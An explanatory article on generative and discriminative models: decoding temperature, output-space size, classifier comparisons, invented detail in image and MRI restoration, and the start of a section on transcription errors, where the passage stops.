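# Generative and discriminative models: why generated outputs are hard to constrain, and what follows when other systems act on them

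## What discriminative and generative models compute

In machine learning, a discriminative model takes an input and returns a label or a number. For example, a spam filter returns "spam" or "not spam", and a credit model returns a score. A generative model describes how the data themselves are distributed, so it can be used to produce new data, such as text, images, sound or computer code. Statisticians first met the distinction as a choice between two ways of building a classifier. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) traces the generative way back at least to Ronald Fisher's discriminant analysis of 1936. The distinction now matters in practice because nobody can list every possible output of a system that composes paragraphs, as the designer of a spam filter can. Programs, police forces, courts and hospitals now act on such outputs, some of which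 are false.

Both kinds of model work with probabilities. A probability distribution lists every possible outcome with a number for each; no number is negative, and they sum to one. For the next message to reach a mailbox, the distribution might be 0.2 for spam and 0.8 for other mail. A conditional probability is a probability calculated within a subset of cases. For example, the share of spam among messages that contain the word "prize" may be far above 0.2. That share is written p(spam | "prize") and read as "the probability of spam given 'prize'".

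Here x is the input and y is the answer. p(y|x) is the probability of an answer given an input, p(x,y) is the probability that this input and this answer occur together, and p(x) is the probability of the input itself, or how often a message like this one turns up. A discriminative model models p(y|x). A generative model models p(x,y), or p(x) alone when the data have no labels.

### A spam filter, worked both ways

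Suppose that 20% of mail is spam, and that "prize" appears in 30% of spam and in 1% of other mail. Out of 1,000 messages, 200 are spam, and 60 of those contain the word. Of the 800 other messages, 8 contain it. That makes 68 messages with "prize", 60 of them spam, so p(spam | "prize") is 60/68, or about 0.88. The same calculation in probabilities goes by the name of Bayes' rule:

p(spam | "prize") = p("prize" | spam) × p(spam) / p("prize") = 0.30 × 0.20 / 0.068 = 0.06 / 0.068 ≈ 0.88

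The full joint distribution p(x,y) for this one-word world has four entries:

| | contains "prize" | does not | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| spam | 0.060 | 0.140 | 0.200 |
| other mail | 0.008 | 0.792 | 0.800 |
| total | 0.068 | 0.932 | 1.000 |

A discriminative model learns the 0.88 directly. Training uses labelled messages to adjust the model's internal numbers until its output for messages with "prize" is close to the true share of spam among them. Sorting mail doesn't require knowing how common the word is, and that can't be worked out from the share. If "prize" appeared in 3% of spam and 0.1% of other mail, a tenth as often in each, the answer would still be 0.88.

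A generative model learns the probabilities 0.20, 0.30 and 0.01, and needs an extra step, Bayes' rule, to get the 0.88. The same probabilities can also be used to generate messages. A program can label a message spam with probability 0.20, then include "prize" with probability 0.30 if the message is spam and 0.01 if it is not. Repeating the second step for every word in English, using that word's own probabilities, produces a new message. The words would be in no meaningful order, because the model contains only the frequency of each word. Generating readable mail requires a model of which words follow which.

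### How a language model writes

A language model is a model of that kind, fitted to very large amounts of text. It works in tokens, units of text that are words or parts of words, from a fixed vocabulary. Probability theory has an exact way of breaking a long text into single tokens, the chain rule:

p(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. For example, if each word in "You won a prize" is one token, the probability of the whole text might be 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1, or one in 100,000. A model that can compute these token probabilities for any text therefore defines a probability for every possible text.

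Computing each factor is a classification problem. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) treats this step as an ordinary classifier with one class per vocabulary entry. The program writes by sampling, which means drawing one token at random according to these probabilities, appending it, and running the network again on the longer text, until it draws a special end marker. Sampling produces whole texts with exactly the probabilities that the chain rule assigns them (Karan and Du, *Reasoning with Sampling*, 2025).

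Most systems have a temperature setting that controls the randomness of the output. The system divides every score by the temperature before the softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescaling so that the total is one. For example, if three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 squares them, giving about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 after rescaling. A temperature of 2 takes their square roots, giving about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. The order of the tokens never changes. As the temperature falls towards zero, all the probability gathers on the top token, so "temperature zero" in practice means always taking the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Other common settings limit which tokens can be drawn. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes top-k sampling, which keeps the k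 most likely tokens, and top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a threshold p. All of these settings only adjust probabilities that the model has already computed, without adding any facts from outside.

### Why temperature zero gives neither the likeliest text nor the truest

For a classifier with ten labels, temperature does not change which label ranks first, so it does not affect accuracy. For text, the output at temperature zero may not be the model's best answer, because generating text takes a series of choices, and a good first choice can leave poor options later.

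A variant of an example from Karan and Du uses two tokens, a and b, and texts of length two. Let "ab" have probability 0.40, "ba" 0.30 and "bb" 0.30, while "aa" never occurs. The most likely text is "ab". But the first token is b with probability 0.60, so greedy decoding picks b and produces a text whose probability is only 0.30. Lowering the temperature makes sampling less likely to produce "ab". It does so 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 16% of the time at 0.25, and never at zero. Sharpening the probabilities of whole texts by the same amount as a temperature of 0.25, by raising each to the fourth power, would instead produce "ab" about 61% of the time.

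Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023), in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, call the token-by-token method myopic and give an example closer to practice. A model choosing an action for a robot might give "tap cabinet", "tap door" and "close door" a probability of 0.3 each, with 0.1 left for irrelevant answers. Lowering the temperature can suppress the irrelevant answers, but it also suppresses "close door", which was as likely as each of the other two actions. This happens because both of those actions begin with "tap", giving that first token a probability of 0.6. Raising the temperature doesn't reliably increase variety either. Mattei and Loureiro constructed a two-token model in which, over part of the temperature range, a higher temperature makes whole texts less varied, because a more random first token leads more often to a branch where the second token is nearly certain.

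*Power-SMC* (2026) traces the difference between temperature and whole-text sharpening to how each rescales probabilities. Temperature rescales at every token, whereas whole-text sharpening rescales once, over all complete texts. No computer can do the latter exactly, because it requires a sum with one term for every possible text, but it can be approximated. Karan and Du repeatedly regenerate the end of a draft and keep or discard each new ending according to how probable the whole text has become. Favouring likelier texts in this way can improve results on mathematics and coding problems, where Karan and Du report scores close to, and sometimes above, those of the same models after reinforcement learning, a further round of training by reward.

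The single most likely text can be a bad output. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) recounts a 2019 result by Stahlberg and Byrne, who used exact search on translation models where it was possible and found that the most likely translation of a sentence was often the empty one. Yoshida (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argues that even a perfect model of the data could behave this way if the training text contained a small amount of repetitive noise. Suppose that one training example in a thousand has a blank where the translation should be, and that the proper translations of a sentence are spread evenly over a million acceptable wordings. Each wording then has a probability of about one in a million, so the blank is about a thousand times as likely as any of them, even though almost all the probability lies on good translations.

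At temperature zero, a model that puts most of its probability on the wrong date for a battle will return that date every time. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), which deals with industrial uses, states that a low temperature makes the output more repeatable but cannot prevent errors that stem from missing, outdated or incorrect associations in the model. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures of zero and one for four open models on 1,094 questions, holding everything else fixed. The share of questions with complete recall changed by at most 0.46 percentage points, and the change was not statistically significant for any model.

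Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 models with downloadable weights at four temperatures on questions about documents supplied to them. Temperature zero gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. But one of the higher temperatures produced the least fabrication, meaning invented answers about people or details that the documents do not contain, in 53%. Roig, who works at Kamiwaza AI, takes this as evidence that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination in most models. That seems too strong, because if temperature made no difference, each of the four settings should have come first about a quarter of the time, and zero came first in 47%. The effects are also small. On the shortest documents, the median gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst temperature was about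 2 points, while more than 70 points separated the best model from the worst. Temperature zero had a clearer drawback on long documents, where some models fell into endless repetition, in the worst case 48 times as often as at a temperature of one.

*From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) provides evidence on the other side. It reports that accuracy fell steadily as temperature rose in every model and dataset it covers, with some small models losing over 60% of their accuracy. But the experiment used only questions that each model had already answered correctly, so accuracy could only go down. The results show that randomness can move a model away from a right answer, but the experiment could not measure how often it moves a model away from a wrong one.

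### How many outputs there are

Summing over all possible texts is infeasible because there are too many of them. A model that reads handwritten digits has an output space, the set of everything it can return, of ten labels. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, writing texts of exactly 100 tokens, has 50,000^100 possible outputs, or about 10^470. For comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. The number of possible texts is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the length, and *Noisy Parallel Approximate Decoding for Conditional Recurrent Language Model* (2016) adds that the space has no simple structure that an exact search could exploit. If length is unlimited, the number is infinite, and *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) defines the output space as the infinite set of all strings over the vocabulary. A diffusion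 model that produces colour images of 256 by 256 pixels has roughly 10^473,000 possible outputs. Nearly all of these texts and images are gibberish with a negligible chance of appearing, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each step, 10^100 sensible texts of 100 tokens would remain.

If a classifier has ten labels, an engineer can decide beforehand what should happen after each one. She can read off the exact probability of an unwanted label, or delete the label and rescale the other nine probabilities. Nobody can list all the unwanted texts a generative model might produce, so she needs a rule or a second model that recognises them when they appear. The total probability of breaking the rule is generally another sum over too many texts to compute, so she has to estimate it from samples, which are poor at ruling out rare events. A thousand outputs without a violation are still consistent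 with a violation rate of about 0.3%.

How hard a system is to constrain depends on the structure of its possible outputs as well as their number. A model that forecasts tomorrow's temperature has endless possible outputs, but one line of code keeps them all between −60 and 60 degrees because numbers are ordered. Sentences have no similar order that would let a simple limit separate safe ones from dangerous ones. "Take two tablets" and "take ten tablets" differ by a single token, and no rule can tell which is safe without information about the drug. A program can check some properties of text as it goes along, such as whether every bracket has a partner, but other properties, including truth, depend on the world outside the text.

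### Two senses of "generative"

The word "generative" has two meanings. In statistics, a model is generative if it models its inputs. In everyday use, as in "generative AI", a model is generative if it produces content. A model can be one without the other. A naive Bayes spam filter, which combines word frequencies through Bayes' rule, is generative in the statistical sense but only returns one of two labels. A translation system may model only p(translation | source sentence), which makes it discriminative in the statistical sense even though its output can be any sentence.

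A language model answering a question also looks discriminative under the statistical definition. Li and colleagues describe current practice in sentiment analysis, code completion and reasoning as giving the system a context x and sampling an answer y from p(y|x). A model trained on running text also contains a distribution over questions, since the chain rule splits the probability of a question followed by its answer into p(question) × p(answer | question). Answering the question uses only the second factor.

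The text classifiers that Li and colleagues built show how little separates the two. They added one special token per label to the vocabulary of a small language model and put the correct token at the start of each training comment, so the model learned p(x|y). To classify a new comment, they computed its probability under each label, weighted it by how common that label was, and compared the results. When they moved the label token to the end of the comment, the same kind of network learned p(x) from the comment and p(y|x) from the label. The two arrangements differ in accuracy, but both choose from the same list of labels.

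The size and structure of a system's output space therefore matter more for constraining it than whether it is generative or discriminative. An engineer can restrict even the largest language model to the tokens "yes" and "no" and stop it after one step. The model is still generative, but it now has only two possible outputs. Its answer may still be wrong, as a spam filter's may be, but the program that receives it only has to handle two cases.

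## How the two compare on the same classification task

Engineers can restrict a generative model to a fixed list of labels, so researchers can compare its errors with those of a discriminative model on the same classification task. Statisticians have made such comparisons for about fifty years. The usual summary is that a generative classifier gets close to its best accuracy with fewer examples, while a discriminative one makes fewer errors once examples are plentiful. That result depends on assumptions, and tests on modern neural networks support only part of it.

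### The classical results

In 1975 the statistician Bradley Efron compared linear discriminant analysis, Fisher's generative method, with logistic regression, its discriminative counterpart. He assumed that the measurements in two classes follow normal distributions (bell curves) with different averages but the same spread. Discriminant analysis estimates the averages and the spread, then applies Bayes' rule. Logistic regression converts a weighted sum of the measurements into a probability, and training adjusts the weights to fit the labels. Both methods draw a straight boundary between the classes, so they differ only in how they use the data to place it.

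Efron compared discriminant analysis with logistic regression by their excess error, the amount by which a method's error rate exceeds the lowest rate any classifier could reach. Lee and Wang reprint his figures for large samples and equally common classes in *Does Modeling Lead to More Accurate Classification?*. When the classes overlap so much that even the best classifier is wrong 31% of the time, the excess error of discriminant analysis is 0.995 times that of logistic regression. The ratio falls to 0.64 when the best possible error is 6.7%, and to 0.34 when it is 2.3%. Excess error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of examples, so at a ratio of 0.34 logistic regression needs nearly three times as many examples to do equally well. Examples far from the boundary have little effect on the weights in logistic regression, whereas discriminant analysis uses every example to estimate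 the class averages. Lee and Wang found that discriminant analysis also did better in simulations with as few as 50 examples. But Efron's setting favours discriminant analysis, the generative method, because the data have exactly the form it assumes.

*On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) drops that assumption and compares logistic regression with naive Bayes, which treats the features of an input, such as the presence of particular words, as independent within each class. Real words are not independent. Suppose that "prize" and "winner" always appear together. In the earlier spam example, "prize" multiplies the odds of spam by 30, from 1 to 4 up to 7.5 to 1, a probability of 0.88. Naive Bayes multiplies by 30 again for "winner", although the second word adds no information, and arrives at 225 to 1, or 0.996. Logistic regression can split one weight between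 the two words. With unlimited data, the version of logistic regression that minimises errors finds the best straight boundary, and naive Bayes can at most equal it.

With few training examples, naive Bayes can be more accurate than logistic regression. Naive Bayes estimates how often each feature occurs in each class by counting. The chance that any one of these estimates is off by more than a given margin falls exponentially as examples accumulate, so the number of examples needed to get all of them roughly right grows with the logarithm of the number of features. Logistic regression has to fit its weights jointly, and in the worst case the number of examples it needs grows in proportion to the number of features. Going from 1,000 features to 1,000,000 doubles the number of examples naive Bayes needs and, in the worst case, multiplies the number logistic regression needs by 1,000.

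An engineer cannot work out how many examples to collect from these growth rates alone, and the logarithmic one holds only under certain conditions. Neither class can be very rare, and no feature can be almost certain or almost impossible within a class. The classifier's total score must also rarely fall close to the boundary, where small errors in the estimates would change the answer. Ng and Jordan show that this last condition holds when a fixed share of the features carry information about the label and the features are independent within each class, though weaker conditions can suffice. They ran both methods on 15 public datasets, averaging over 1,000 random splits of each, and the results largely followed the theory. In a few cases logistic regression never caught up, mainly on datasets too small to show whether it eventually would.

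Efron had found a much smaller advantage for the generative method. Ng and Jordan point out that his version of discriminant analysis also estimates how every pair of measurements varies together, which requires at least as many examples as measurements. Naive Bayes therefore seems to learn quickly more because it assumes the measurements are independent than because it models the inputs. The same assumption makes it count the overlapping evidence from "prize" and "winner" twice.

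### Tests on modern networks

Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, repeated the comparison with transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. They trained five kinds of classifier on nine collections of labelled text, including film reviews, news and tweets. Training sets ranged from 128 examples to the full collection (120,000 examples for the largest). The networks had 1, 6 or 12 layers, and there were 2,835 runs in total.

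The discriminative classifier was an encoder, which reads the whole text and returns a label. One generative classifier was a token-by-token (autoregressive) language model with the label placed first. Another was a diffusion model, which learns to restore texts with some or all of their tokens masked. Kasa and colleagues also included a masked language model, which learns to restore texts with a smaller share of tokens masked. They call it pseudo-generative because it only approximates a model of the whole text.

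| Network size | Few training examples | All training examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | all close to chance | encoder best |
| 6 layers | diffusion model best | encoder ahead of diffusion model |
| 12 layers | autoregressive and diffusion models ahead of encoder | masked language model best |

The classical pattern appears clearly only in the middle row. The smallest networks show no generative advantage, and among the largest ones the purely discriminative model does not perform best even with all the data. Kasa and colleagues suggest that learning to predict the text helps a large network learn the labels, while a small network lacks the capacity for both. They trained every model from scratch, which keeps the comparison fair. But engineers often start from a model already trained on a large body of text, and these results may not apply there.

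Li and colleagues tested a different situation, in which the data change after training. A discriminative model can learn a shortcut, a feature that usually accompanies the right label but has nothing to do with it. For example, few men in a collection of celebrity photographs are blond, so a model trained to recognise blond hair may learn to rely on the person's sex. Its accuracy then looks good overall but is poor for blond men. Li and colleagues measured accuracy on ordinary test data and a harder test, which used either the group with the worst results or data from a new source, such as another hospital. For the satellite images, the harder test combined the two.

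| Dataset | Discriminative, ordinary test | Generative, ordinary test | Discriminative, harder test | Generative, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (bird photographs) | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue images) | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

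The discriminative columns show results from standard training. Discriminative methods designed to counter shortcuts narrowed some of the gaps, and on CelebA the best of them scored 68.9% on the harder test, about the same as the generative classifier. The large gain on Waterbirds also came partly from an image encoder pretrained on other data. When Li and colleagues replaced it with a simpler encoder fitted to each dataset, the generative score on the harder test fell to 61.7%, still nearly twice the discriminative score.

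Their explanation is that a discriminative model has little left to learn once the shortcut gives the right label for most training examples. A generative classifier has to account for the whole input, so training continues to adjust it. This is supported by the comment classifiers described earlier, which differ only in whether the label token comes first or last. With the label last, the network scored 91.7% on ordinary comments and 35.4% on the worst group. With the label first, it scored 79.8% and 61.4%. Putting the label first greatly improved results for the worst group but more than doubled the error rate on ordinary comments, from about 8% to 20%. A moderator whose incoming comments resemble the training data would therefore do better with the label last.

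Li and colleagues also compared discriminant analysis with logistic regression on artificial data with one reliable feature, one shortcut that was right 90% of the time, and about a thousand features of noise. When the reliable feature varied little within each class, discriminant analysis did not rely on the shortcut and did much better than logistic regression on examples where the shortcut was wrong. But discriminant analysis did worse on both tests when the reliable feature was four times as variable.

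A model that resists shortcuts can still be vulnerable to other kinds of disturbance. Kasa and colleagues deleted random tokens from the input until the F1 score, a standard measure of accuracy, fell by 10%. Among 12-layer models, this meant deleting 51% of the tokens for the encoder, 54% for the diffusion model and only 38% for the autoregressive model.

Generative classifiers also take more computation to run. Autoregressive ones need one pass through the network for every label, so a task with 1,000 labels takes 1,000 passes, while an encoder needs only one. For images, Li and colleagues added random noise to each picture 100 times and measured, for each label, how well the network removed it. With two labels, this takes 200 passes through a network with 395 million adjustable numbers, while the smallest discriminative model needs one pass through a network with 26 million. They call the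 computation these classifiers need, especially the image ones, "impractically high" at present.

### What each does with a missing feature

Generative classifiers have another advantage when part of the input is missing. Suppose that the spam filter also checks for links, and that 60% of spam and 20% of other mail contains one, independently of "prize" within each class. A message with "prize" and a link is then spam with probability 0.96, and a message with "prize" and no link with probability 0.79. If part of a message is unreadable, so that nobody knows whether it has a link, the generative model adds up both possibilities:

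spam: 0.20 × 0.30 × (0.60 + 0.40) = 0.060

other mail: 0.80 × 0.01 × (0.20 + 0.80) = 0.008

Each bracket sums to one, so the missing feature drops out and the answer is 0.060/0.068, or about 0.88, the same as for a filter that doesn't use links.

A standard discriminative model has learned 0.96 for messages with a link and 0.79 for those without, so it needs the link value as input. If the program enters "no link" by default, the answer is 0.79. The engineer could average the two answers, weighting the 0.96 by 55%, the share of "prize" messages that contain a link, which again gives 0.88. But a discriminative model does not contain that share, so she would have to estimate it separately. If she expects missing values, she can also include "unknown" as a third value during training.

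Summing is correct only if the gap carries no information about the class. If spammers deliberately make links unreadable, a message with an unreadable link is more likely to be spam than the calculated probability. Summing also takes much more computation in models that do not treat features as independent. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have to score 50,000 versions of a sentence to sum over one missing token in the middle, and 2.5 billion versions for two.

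A program can also use the 55% to fill in the missing value. It draws "link" 55% of the time and "no link" otherwise, then saves the completed record. The classifier now returns 0.96 or 0.79 instead of 0.88, and later readers of the record can't tell an invented link from an observed one. Summing and drawing both use the model's estimates of which values tend to occur together, so a model that can sum over a missing feature can also make one up. Similarly, the network that Li and colleagues trained to recognise blond hair could produce portraits of people who do not exist. It reached 90% accuracy, averaged over the two labels, even though its portraits had obvious flaws, because classifying a photograph correctly only required assigning it a higher probability under the right label than under the wrong one.

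### When no label fits

A discriminative model will not generate a portrait, but it has to choose a label even when none fits, because the probabilities of its labels sum to one. For example, a filter that checks only for the word "prize" labels a string of random letters "other mail" with probability 0.85 because the word is absent.

A classifier can assign a very high probability to a class even when the input probably belongs to neither class. Suppose that, in Efron's setting, there is a single measurement x and two equally common classes centred at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. The correct formula for the probability of the upper class is 1/(1 + e^(−2x)), which gives 0.88 for a typical member of that class at x = 1. At x = 10, it gives 0.999999998, although that reading is nine standard deviations above the class average and more likely to come from a broken sensor than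 from either class. The probability is so high because the formula compares the two classes only with each other, and a reading of 10 is vastly less probable under the lower class than under the upper one.

A generative classifier returns the same number, because Bayes' rule divides by p(x), which removes the information that the input is extremely improbable. Unlike a discriminative model, though, it estimates p(x), so its designer can check that value first and set such inputs aside, provided the estimate is still accurate so far from the training data. Good calibration, meaning that answers given with 90% probability are right about 90% of the time, does not solve the problem. Kasa and colleagues found the encoder well calibrated on a five-level sentiment dataset at every training-set size, but they tested it on ordinary sentences, for which one of the five labels was correct.

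A classifier's wrong answers come from a known list of labels. A system that reads handwritten digits can confuse them in only 90 ways, since each of the ten digits has nine wrong labels. The designer can count how often each confusion occurs in testing and, for example, send every uncertain 7 to a clerk. A wrong label can still do serious harm, such as when a tumour is missed or a false face recognition match leads to the arrest of an innocent person. The designer's estimates also hold only while the inputs resemble the test data. In the Camelyon tests, the standard discriminative classifier mislabelled about 5% of tissue images from the hospitals it had trained on and 22% of those from a new hospital. If the new hospital planned its checks around the first figure, it would face more than four times as many errors as it expected.

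## How generators fill in missing parts of images and recordings

A generative spam filter can invent a missing link value because it has learned which values tend to occur together. Programs that sharpen a blurred photograph, enlarge a small one or repair a scratched one do the same with thousands of missing values. These tasks have many solutions because different originals can produce the same damaged picture. Suppose a program shrinks an image by replacing two neighbouring pixels with their average, and the average is 100 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. The original pixels could have been any of 201 pairs of whole numbers, such as 100 and 100 or 50 and 150. An image shrunk fourfold in each direction keeps only one number for every 16. Most ways of filling in the missing values would look like noise, but many would still look like a photograph.

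In 2020, researchers at Duke University released PULSE, a program that enlarged tiny portraits by searching the outputs of a face generator for a face that, when shrunk, matched the portrait. From a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, it produced the face of a white man. Shrinking the result and comparing it with the input could not reveal the mistake, because the program had chosen the face for that match. The same comparison could not reveal a wrong face in a sharpened photograph of a police suspect.

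### The price of a realistic answer

In the simplest example, a single value is missing. It was equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the remaining data gives no clue as to which. A program that returns 0, halfway between the two, is always off by 1, so its mean squared error (the average of the squared differences from the truth) is 1. But no original ever had the value 0. A generator that returns only realistic values picks +1 or −1 at random. It is right half the time and off by 2 the other half, so its squared error is either 0 or 4, and its mean squared error is 2.

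Averaging the possible versions of a missing image region avoids committing to one of them, but it produces a blur. If an edge is equally likely to lie in either of two places, the average has a grey band between those places. A generator instead draws one sharp edge, and a viewer can't tell from the picture that the other position was just as likely.

### How a diffusion model settles on one picture

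Most current image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise. During training, a program takes a clean image and adds noise to every pixel:

noisy value = original value + σ × random number

The random number comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and σ sets the noise level, from barely visible to so strong that nothing of the image remains. The network receives the noisy image and σ, and is trained to estimate the original with the smallest possible mean squared error. The estimate that minimizes this error is the average of all the originals that could have produced the noisy image, weighted by their probability, which is a blur at high noise levels.

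To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise. It uses the network to estimate the clean image, moves the noisy image part of the way towards that estimate, and repeats this at a lower noise level. In the simplest version, halving the noise means moving halfway. The table shows these steps for a lost value of +1 or −1, starting from a random value of 10 and using the exact formula for the best estimate instead of a trained network.

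| Noise level σ | Noisy value | Estimate of the original |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.00 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 5.05 | 0.20 |
| 2.5 | 2.62 | 0.40 |
| 1.25 | 1.51 | 0.75 |
| 0.625 | 1.13 | 0.99 |

The first estimate is close to the cautious answer of 0. Each later step treats the current noisy value as evidence about an original, even though that value began as a random number. The process ends at +1, but it would have ended at −1 if it had started at −10. Practical systems use smaller steps, and many add a little new noise at each step, but chance still determines anything the input doesn't determine.

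Engineers can condition a diffusion model on a damaged picture in two main ways. They can train the network on pairs of damaged and clean images, with the damaged one as an extra input, so that its estimates average only over originals that fit both the noisy image and the damaged one. Or they can train it on clean images alone and correct its output during generation. At each step, the program damages the current estimate in the same way the picture was damaged, for example by shrinking it, and compares the result with the damaged picture. It then shifts the noisy image to reduce the difference. *HalluGen* (2025) applies a method of the second kind, diffusion posterior sampling, to brain scans. Its network learned from high-quality scans of 256 by 256 pixels and then restored copies that had been blurred and reduced fourfold to imitate a weaker scanner.

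Both methods correct the result where it differs from what remains of the damaged picture. They cannot correct the parts where nothing remains, such as the lost sign, because there is nothing to compare them with.

### Trade-offs that no restoration method escapes

Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that the conflict between realism and accuracy is general. They define distortion as the average difference between the restored image and the original, on any measure of difference. Perceptual quality depends on how far the distribution of restored images is from the distribution of real ones, regardless of the particular original. If an ideal judge sees one image that is equally likely to be real or restored, the judge's chance of guessing correctly is ½ + d/2, where d is the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance is 0 for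 identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. In the small example, the judge always identifies a restored 0, but guesses correctly only half the time when the restored value is a randomly chosen +1 or −1.

Their theorem concerns the best realism that any method can reach at a given level of distortion. Allowing more distortion never makes this optimum worse, and the curve is convex under a mild condition on the distance used to measure realism. Near the most accurate end of the curve, a small gain in accuracy therefore requires a large loss of realism. They also showed that perfect realism never requires more than twice the lowest possible squared error. Sampling from the posterior, which means drawing from the distribution of originals given the damaged picture, always gives exactly twice that minimum.

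Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, worked out the whole curve for squared error and one particular distance between distributions, the Wasserstein-2 distance. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives their formula as

D(P) = D* + (max{P* − P, 0})²

where P is the distance allowed, D* the lowest possible error, and P* the distance of the cautious estimates from real images. In the small example, D* and P* are both 1. A program that returns +½ or −½ at random is at a distance of ½, and its mean squared error is 1 + ¼, or 1.25.

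The doubling is a worst case. Suppose the damaged input includes a hint about the sign, and the hint is right 90% of the time. The cautious estimate is now 0.8 in the direction of the hint, with a mean squared error of 0.36. Sampling from the posterior doubles this error to 0.72. A program that repeats the hint has an error of only 0.40, which is 11% higher than the cautious estimate's. It is also perfectly realistic by Blau and Michaeli's definition, because it returns +1 and −1 equally often, as real values do.

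Choosing the most probable restoration does not always work well. Blau and Michaeli added noise to images of handwritten digits from a collection in which one image in eleven was blank. As the noise increased, the most probable original was increasingly often the blank, because the blanks are all identical, while the digits all differ. The empty translations described earlier have the same cause. In a comparison of 16 programs that enlarge photographs fourfold, none combined the best accuracy with the best realism. The most realistic programs had nearly twice the lowest mean squared error.

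Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, replaced distortion with uncertainty, meaning how widely the errors are spread. They measure it by entropy power, which for a single value is the variance of a normal distribution with the same entropy. The inherent uncertainty of a restoration problem is the entropy power of the original given the damaged picture, and no method's uncertainty can be lower. Their definition of realism is also stricter than Blau and Michaeli's. For each damaged picture, the restored images must have the same distribution as the originals that could have produced it, so repeating the hint no longer counts as perfectly realistic.

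They proved that the uncertainty of any method is at least η times the inherent uncertainty, where η rises from 1 to 2 as realism becomes perfect. The 2 arises because a perfectly realistic restoration and the true original are two independent draws from the same distribution. The variance of the difference between two such draws is twice the variance of one. For normal distributions the entropy power exactly doubles, and for others it at least doubles. The exact form of η depends on the number of values in the image, d, and on P, here the Rényi divergence of order ½ between the two distributions:

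η = 2e^(2P/d) − √((2e^(2P/d) − 1)² − 1)

With P fixed at 1, η rises from about 1.40 for ten values to about 1.91 for a thousand. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is more severe for larger images, although a fixed divergence is also harder to meet for a larger image. The theory treats pixel values as continuous. It would give an inherent uncertainty of zero for a value that can only be +1 or −1, so it does not replace the simpler calculation.

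Cohen and colleagues tested the theory on enlarged photographs and on pictures in which diffusion models filled in missing regions. No method had both low uncertainty and high realism. Entropy is very hard to estimate for images, so they used an upper bound calculated from the covariance of the errors, which is closely related to squared error. The results are therefore less independent of the older trade-off than they appear. High uncertainty is also not a direct count of invented details, although the researchers use "hallucination" and "uncertainty" almost interchangeably.

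### Invented and missing detail in medical scans

Hospitals often shorten magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans by taking only some of the measurements needed for a complete image, and software fills in the rest. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) describes a test that kept only a third of the measurements from a complete brain scan. A U-Net, a type of network widely used to restore images, reconstructed the scan but left out a sulcus, one of the grooves in the surface of the brain, and distorted the folds around it. A standard U-Net always returns the same reconstruction for the same input, so a program can get anatomy wrong even without random sampling.

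Such errors can add features or remove them. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) reproduces one published reconstruction that added a sulcus (a groove in the brain's surface) and another that removed the evidence of a torn meniscus (cartilage in the knee). Someone reading the second image could miss an injury that the full data show.

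One possible safeguard is to simulate the scanner's measurements from the reconstructed image and compare them with the real ones. This catches some errors, but it can miss the loss of a detail that hardly affects the reduced measurements. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) reports experiments in which such details were pasted into brain scans, and the network produced nearly the same reconstruction with or without them. If a pasted detail had been part of the patient's true anatomy, the reconstruction would have lost it, and the comparison would not have revealed the error.

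*Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) separates visible artefacts, which a viewer can often spot in the restored image alone, from details that look reasonable but disagree with the original. The usual image-quality scores do not directly test for such disagreement. Researchers find it by comparing the restored image with the original, but a hospital that has taken only the short scan has no original to compare. All of these examples come from test data, so they show that reconstruction can change anatomy but not how often it has misled a doctor.

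### Why transcription models write over silence

Speech recognition has a similar problem, most thoroughly documented in Whisper, a model OpenAI released in 2022. Whisper's encoder converts up to 30 seconds of sound into numbers. Its decoder, a language model, writes the transcript using token probabilities that depend on both those numbers and the preceding text. When the sound contains little information about words, the probabilities mostly reflect which sentences were common in the training transcripts.

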